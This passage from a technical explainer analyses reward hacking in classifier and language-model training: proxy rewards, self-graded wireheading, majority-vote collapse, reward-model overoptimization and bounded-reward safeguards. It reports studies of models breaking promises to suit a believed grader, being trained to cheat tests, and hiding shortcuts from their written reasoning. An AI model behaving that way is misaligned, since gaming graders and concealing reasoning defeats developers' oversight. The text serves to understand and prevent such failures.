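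False alarms nearly doubled, although precision fell only slightly. For every 100 real findings, the model detected 26 more than before, while its false findings rose from about 33 to 64. A hospital that screens for disease might accept that trade-off, while one that confirms diagnoses might not. If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, moving the alarm threshold offers the same trade-off without a reward or retraining.

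## Learned rewards and reward hacking

A designer who sets a reward for each class knows the reward for every answer. When another model supplies the reward, nobody knows all its scores in advance, and some will be too high. The model's score is therefore a proxy reward, which can differ from what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward while the intended result stays the same or gets worse.

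### How reward hacking differs from similar failures

Suppose a reward network scores labels for photographs and gives "cat" a high score whenever the photograph contains a sofa. A classifier trained on these scores will start to label dogs on sofas "cat", which raises its average reward but lowers its accuracy.

An overfitted classifier has learned details of its training examples, so it earns less reward on new photographs and also gets more of them wrong. The sofa classifier keeps earning a high reward on new photographs, and only true labels expose the problem. Miscalibration is usually milder. The sharpening described earlier leaves the most probable class unchanged, and a correction to the outputs can often repair it, whereas hacking can change the answer itself. (If the designer mainly wanted accurate probabilities, expected accuracy is itself a proxy, and sharpening hacks it.)

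The closest equivalent to reward hacking in cross-entropy training is learning wrong labels. But an annotator's mistake exists before training starts and affects one answer to one photograph. A reward network scores every answer to every input, so the classifier can learn to exploit scoring errors that no one has seen.

Some classifiers also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. A classifier trained with plain cross-entropy can learn that shortcut too, because the flaw is in the choice of training images.

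### Why exact agreement leaves little to hack

The case for the agreement reward has four steps:

1. The program compares the chosen class with a stored label, and the classifier can't change the label or the comparison.
2. On each example, only the label earns a reward.
3. If the label is right, the only way to raise the reward is to make the right answer more probable.
4. On the training examples, reward and correctness can therefore differ only where a label is wrong or the comparison misreads an answer.

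A checker can wrongly judge whether two written answers match, which can't happen when it compares two class numbers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict exact rule | 10.1% | 0.3% |
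| More flexible exact rule | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, score of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, score of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The exact rules fail mainly by rejecting correct answers, which wastes training signal but leaves little to exploit. The reward model accepts many wrong answers, even at a threshold where it rejects more correct answers than the flexible rule does. With a learned reward, any answer can get the highest score, so the second step of the argument fails.

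### How far cross-entropy protects the classifier

In the mixed loss, cross-entropy pulls against a bad reward. Suppose an example has a correct label, and the reward model scores one wrong class δ above the correct one and all other classes lower. At the optimum, any probability that doesn't go to the label goes to the overrated class, so the loss is, apart from a constant,

L = −log p + λδp.

Its derivative is −1/p + λδ. While λδ is at most 1, this is negative for every p below 1, so the optimum is p = 1 and the error has no effect on it. Above 1, the optimum is

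p = 1/(λδ),

and the wrong class gets the rest. It becomes the more probable class once λδ exceeds 2. For δ = 0.1:

| λ | λδ | Correct class | Overrated class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 4 | 25% | 75% |

Below the threshold, the error still slows learning. With two classes, it multiplies the cross-entropy update by 1 − λδp, which is 0.55 at λ = 5, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

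A smaller reward error is enough to change the prediction on an ambiguous input. If the better answer is right with probability μ, the other one overtakes it at λδ = 4μ − 2. This threshold is 2 when μ = 1, but only 0.8 for a photograph that annotators label "dog" 70% of the time, so an error of δ = 0.1 changes that prediction at λ = 8.

All of this depends on δ being small. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, δ can't exceed 1, and any λ up to 1 is safe on correctly labelled examples. But many reward models output unbounded scores. In one of Tao and colleagues' runs, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40. With an error of 30 points on that scale, the optimum starts to shift at λ = 0.033 and the answer reverses at λ = 0.067.

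Unlabelled examples have no cross-entropy term, so their loss is just −λJ. It is lowest when the classifier chooses the class the reward model scores highest, however small that class's lead or the value of λ. The same is true of hidden choices, such as the reasoning a language model writes before its label. Labelled examples can still help indirectly, because they train the same network.

### A reward network trained by the classifier's own loss

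An engineer might add a network that scores each class and train it together with the classifier on the mixed loss. If rₖ is the score for class k, the derivative of the loss with respect to rₖ is −λπₖ. This is never positive, so gradient descent raises every score, much as it raises a trainable λ. Nothing in the loss connects the scores to the labels. (In sampled code, letting gradients through the reward pushes the scores down instead, as described under coding errors.)

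If the scores can't exceed 1, they all approach 1. J is then 1 whatever the classifier answers, and the reward term no longer has any effect. Unbounded scores are more dangerous, because the scores of the most probable classes rise fastest. For the fox photograph, the network gives 0.665 to cat, 0.245 to dog and 0.090 to fox. Once the three scores have risen by a total of 1, "cat" has gained 0.575 more than "fox". This lead acts as δ, and it can grow until it outweighs cross-entropy.

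The closest experiment is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. After each answer, the model graded itself between 0 and 1. This grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward was the true score.

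When Llama's reward for writing summaries was the grade it gave them itself, those grades reached about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, a form of reward hacking in which the system manipulates the measurement itself. With an outside reward and no self-grading, the true score was about 0.20.

The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 on summaries but only by 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks are more vulnerable, but the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. A model that gets 80% of the reviews right and always gives itself the top grade has a gap of 0.20, so the smaller figure doesn't show that classification is safer. The self-graded models also trained without labels, unlike a classifier with a mixed loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a self-graded reward saturates, but weaker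 evidence that a classifier's accuracy would fall.

Scores trained without labels can become useless in other ways. In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019), reward functions trained alongside policies sometimes became zero everywhere and could get stuck there. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a scoring method for finding the first mistake in a written solution. The method favored marking the first step wrong in every solution, or no step wrong in any, until it included a correction for both.

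### A reward for agreeing with the model's own majority answer

A program without labels can sample several answers to each input, treat the most common one as the label, and reward agreement with it. This can work at first because the majority is often right. But with enough samples, the reward always goes to the answer that is already most probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of this answer converges to 1, even if it is wrong.

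*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that making the model explore other answers can keep the right answer among the samples. But exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can't overturn a wrong majority.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 sampled answers per problem. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy was about the same as when it was trained with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward suddenly rose. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

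That answer gets the maximum reward for consistency. Similarly, an image classifier that labels every photograph a cat gets J = 1, and its accuracy equals the share of cats. Smaller changes are also hard to detect from the reward. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of samples that agreed with the majority on a set of competition problems. That share rose much faster than in training with true answers, but without a corresponding improvement in accuracy.

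Rewarding agreement with the majority answer is also riskier when a classifier has few classes. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect in mathematics, where even if the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly earn 0. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so if the majority picks it, every sample gets the wrong reward.

Cross-entropy on labelled data can break this loop if λ is small. Suppose a two-class classifier misclassifies a labelled example. The majority class gets a reward of 1 and the label gets 0, so δ = 1 and p moves towards 1/λ. If λ is below 2, p passes 0.5 on the way, the majority changes, and the reward then supports the label. At λ = 5, p settles at 0.2 and the example stays misclassified.

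Other remedies bring in outside information. TRUER trains a correction model on labelled problems separate from the target ones, emphasizing cases where the majority answer is wrong and a minority answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives verified answers more weight in the vote. It finds that the majority is wrong much more often on harder problems, so self-agreement is least reliable where the model most needs to improve. Shafayat and colleagues similarly found that training only on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse considerably.

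### A frozen reward model optimized for too long

A frozen reward model can't raise its own scores, but the policy can still learn to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (released in 2022, published in 2023). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's judgements, then optimized a policy against the proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

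They measured optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. If d is its square root, the gain in gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

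Training the reward model on more data raises the limit, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the paper's theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

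Real training runs can fail much more abruptly. Tao and colleagues trained a model on problems with hard-to-check answers, using a frozen reward model as the only source of reward. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150, while the average reward kept climbing. The same reward model caused no collapse on problems with easily checked answers. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2024) reports an error of the kind that a policy can exploit. Its reward model gave an empty summary a score of 6.66, above the trained model's average of 6.13.

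They also adapted symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels, to reinforcement learning and reported better summaries. The loss is better suited to rewards that are wrong at random than to rewards that consistently favor empty text.

A classifier chooses among far fewer answers than a text generator, so it has fewer reward-model errors to exploit. Suppose the right answer should score 1 and every wrong answer 0, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Among nine wrong classes, the highest score averages about 0.45, so the right class usually scores highest. Among a million wrong texts, the highest score averages about 1.46, which is above the right answer's average of 1.

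The damage a frozen reward can do to a classifier is also limited. If training maximizes the reward completely, the classifier gives each input the class that the reward model scores highest, so the two have the same accuracy. An engineer can measure the reward model's accuracy before training. If the reward model picks the right class for 90% of held-out photographs and the classifier already gets 92% right, optimizing the reward for long enough will make the classifier worse.

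### Errors that don't matter and errors that help

The effect of a reward error depends on where it occurs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on policy-gradient training:

- **Harmful:** a bad answer scores above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if that answer is more probable than the best one, because training may stall on it.
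- **Benign:** the wrongly scored answer is very improbable, or its score is below the policy's average reward. Such answers generally don't gain probability.
- **Beneficial:** a mediocre answer scores too low, which stops the policy from settling on it.

A reward model's errors can be beneficial because a softmax policy moves each logit by the answer's probability times its advantage. In one of their examples, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the best answer has probability 0.01, the mediocre one 0.50 and the others 0.49 combined, the average reward is −0.08, so the mediocre answer's logit rises by 0.44 and the best answer's by only 0.011. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its logit falls slightly and only the best answer's rises.

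Their main theorem is that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out improbable enough. The policy first puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and then has to escape, which is the self-trapping that Mei and Osband described. If ε is the best answer's initial probability, the delayed run takes at least on the order of ε^(−14/13) steps, and the run with the "wrong" reward takes at most on the order of 1/ε. The guaranteed ratio between the two run lengths grows slowly, by a factor of about 1.7 for each thousandfold drop in ε, though the real ratio may be greater. The theorem assumes a single input, exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer.

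Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit in practice. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be, for example, to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

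The same thing can happen when a model rates reviews from one to five stars. A natural partial-credit reward subtracts a quarter of a point for each star of error. Suppose a review deserves five stars, but the model usually answers four. The last two columns give the change in each logit per unit of step size.

| Rating | Probability | Partial credit | Change with partial credit | Change with exact match |
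|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.031 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.036 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.028 | −0.013 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.076 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.019 | +0.048 |

Partial credit raises the four-star logit four times as fast as the five-star one. An exact-match reward raises only the five-star logit.

In the mixed loss this is rarely a problem. Cross-entropy lowers the four-star logit by 0.55, and the reward would need a λ above 7.3 to reverse that. If the label is certain, the optimum is also p = 1 at every λ, since four stars never earns more than five. The risk is greater for a language model that learns its final rating from reward alone. Exact match is the better choice there if the model sometimes gives the right rating but usually gives a neighboring one. If it almost never gives the right rating, exact match gives hardly any signal, and partial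 credit may be the only way to start. If users mainly care about how far off the ratings are, partial credit measures what they want.

### Combining exact checks with learned scores

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses an exact check to limit what a reward model can do. The program samples several answers to a problem and divides them into those that pass the check and those that fail. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow range:

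- Answers that fail get between −α and α.
- Answers that pass get between 1 − β and 1 + β.

With α = β = 0.05, a failed answer gets a reward of at most 0.05 and a passed one at least 0.95, so a failed answer can't outrank a passed one, however high its raw score. HERO also gives up to three times the normal weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base. GPT-4o judged the answers on the hard-to-check tests.

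| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Exact check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Both | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Both | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

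HERO did best in every row and on the averages for a second model. Combining the exact check and the reward model's score in a weighted average scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the easy-to-check tests across three weightings, about the same as the exact check alone. The limits on the scores therefore matter, though part of HERO's gain comes from the extra weight on some problems. Without that extra weight, accuracy on these tests was 60.8%. A reward model ten times as large made little difference.

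The limits are weaker when every answer fails the check, because GRPO's rescaling enlarges small differences in score. If eight failed answers have scores spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the best of them gets an advantage of about 1.5. The reward model's scores alone then determine the update. This lets HERO learn from problems that would otherwise give no signal, but it also allows reward hacking.

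An ordinary classifier trained on labelled data would gain little from HERO. Only one class passes the check for each example, so the learned score could only rank the wrong classes, which is a weak form of partial credit. The method suits language models that reason before they classify, because many different outputs can end in the right label and a learned score could rank those with sounder reasoning higher.

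### Evidence from large language models

Højmark and colleagues studied a related tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may never hack a reward if the grader happens to reward the right thing.

One experiment measured how much a model's behavior depends on what it has been told its grader rewards. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task for the first copy and one that rewards honesty for the second. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. For a version from late in the run, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate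 experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This result could matter for a safety classifier built on a large language model, which might learn to predict which verdict a grader would prefer and output that. Nobody has shown this for a model trained only to output labels. The result hardly applies to an image classifier, which has no representation of graders.

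Classifiers that explain their verdicts may also learn to hide how they reached them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Similarly, if a developer penalizes a safety classifier for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, such as judging a message by a single word, the classifier can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A reward for reasoning that looks good could have the same effect. Rewarding only the final label, as GTA does apart from its format reward, avoids this direct pressure on the explanation.

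### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to bound the reward. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ no greater than 1, a wrong score can't move the optimum on a correctly labelled example. The HERO experiments support narrow limits where an exact check is reliable, since α = 0.05 worked best on easy-to-check problems and wider ranges added noise. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also uses an exact rule for part of its reward, to counter a model that had learned to earn high scores by praising its own output.

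Freezing the reward prevents it from changing to suit the classifier. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy when Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model instead of the model being trained. In Africa and Ting's experiment, separating the grade from the reward reduced the excess from 0.92 to about 0.55 on summaries, and to around zero or below on the other tasks.

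Freezing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a frozen reward model saw its score on a mathematics test fall from 58% to below 52% after about 120 steps, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. Updating the reward model alongside the policy prevented the collapse. These updates need correct examples from outside the training loop; otherwise, the reward model is again trained to favor the classifier's outputs.

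Developers often add a KL-divergence penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. In a summary post, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues report that the penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty can slow the policy's drift from its starting point, but stopping training early can also limit that drift. Shafayat and colleagues' runs collapsed despite a small KL penalty.

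Early stopping requires some true labels that are not used in training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and the best stopping point on those problems was close to the best stopping point on all their other tests. With one answer per problem and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone shifts the result on a set this small by about four percentage points, so it can reveal a collapse but not a slow decline.

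A sudden jump in the reward is also a warning sign. In both the DAPO and the Cooper runs, the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. A steady rise is harder to interpret, because the reward also rises when training is going well, so the engineer needs to plot it next to top-1 accuracy on the held-out labels. These checks have to be frequent, because accuracy can fall quickly. In Tao and colleagues' run, it fell by more than 55 points in 50 steps, so checking only every 100 steps would have been too late to catch the problem before it ruined the model.
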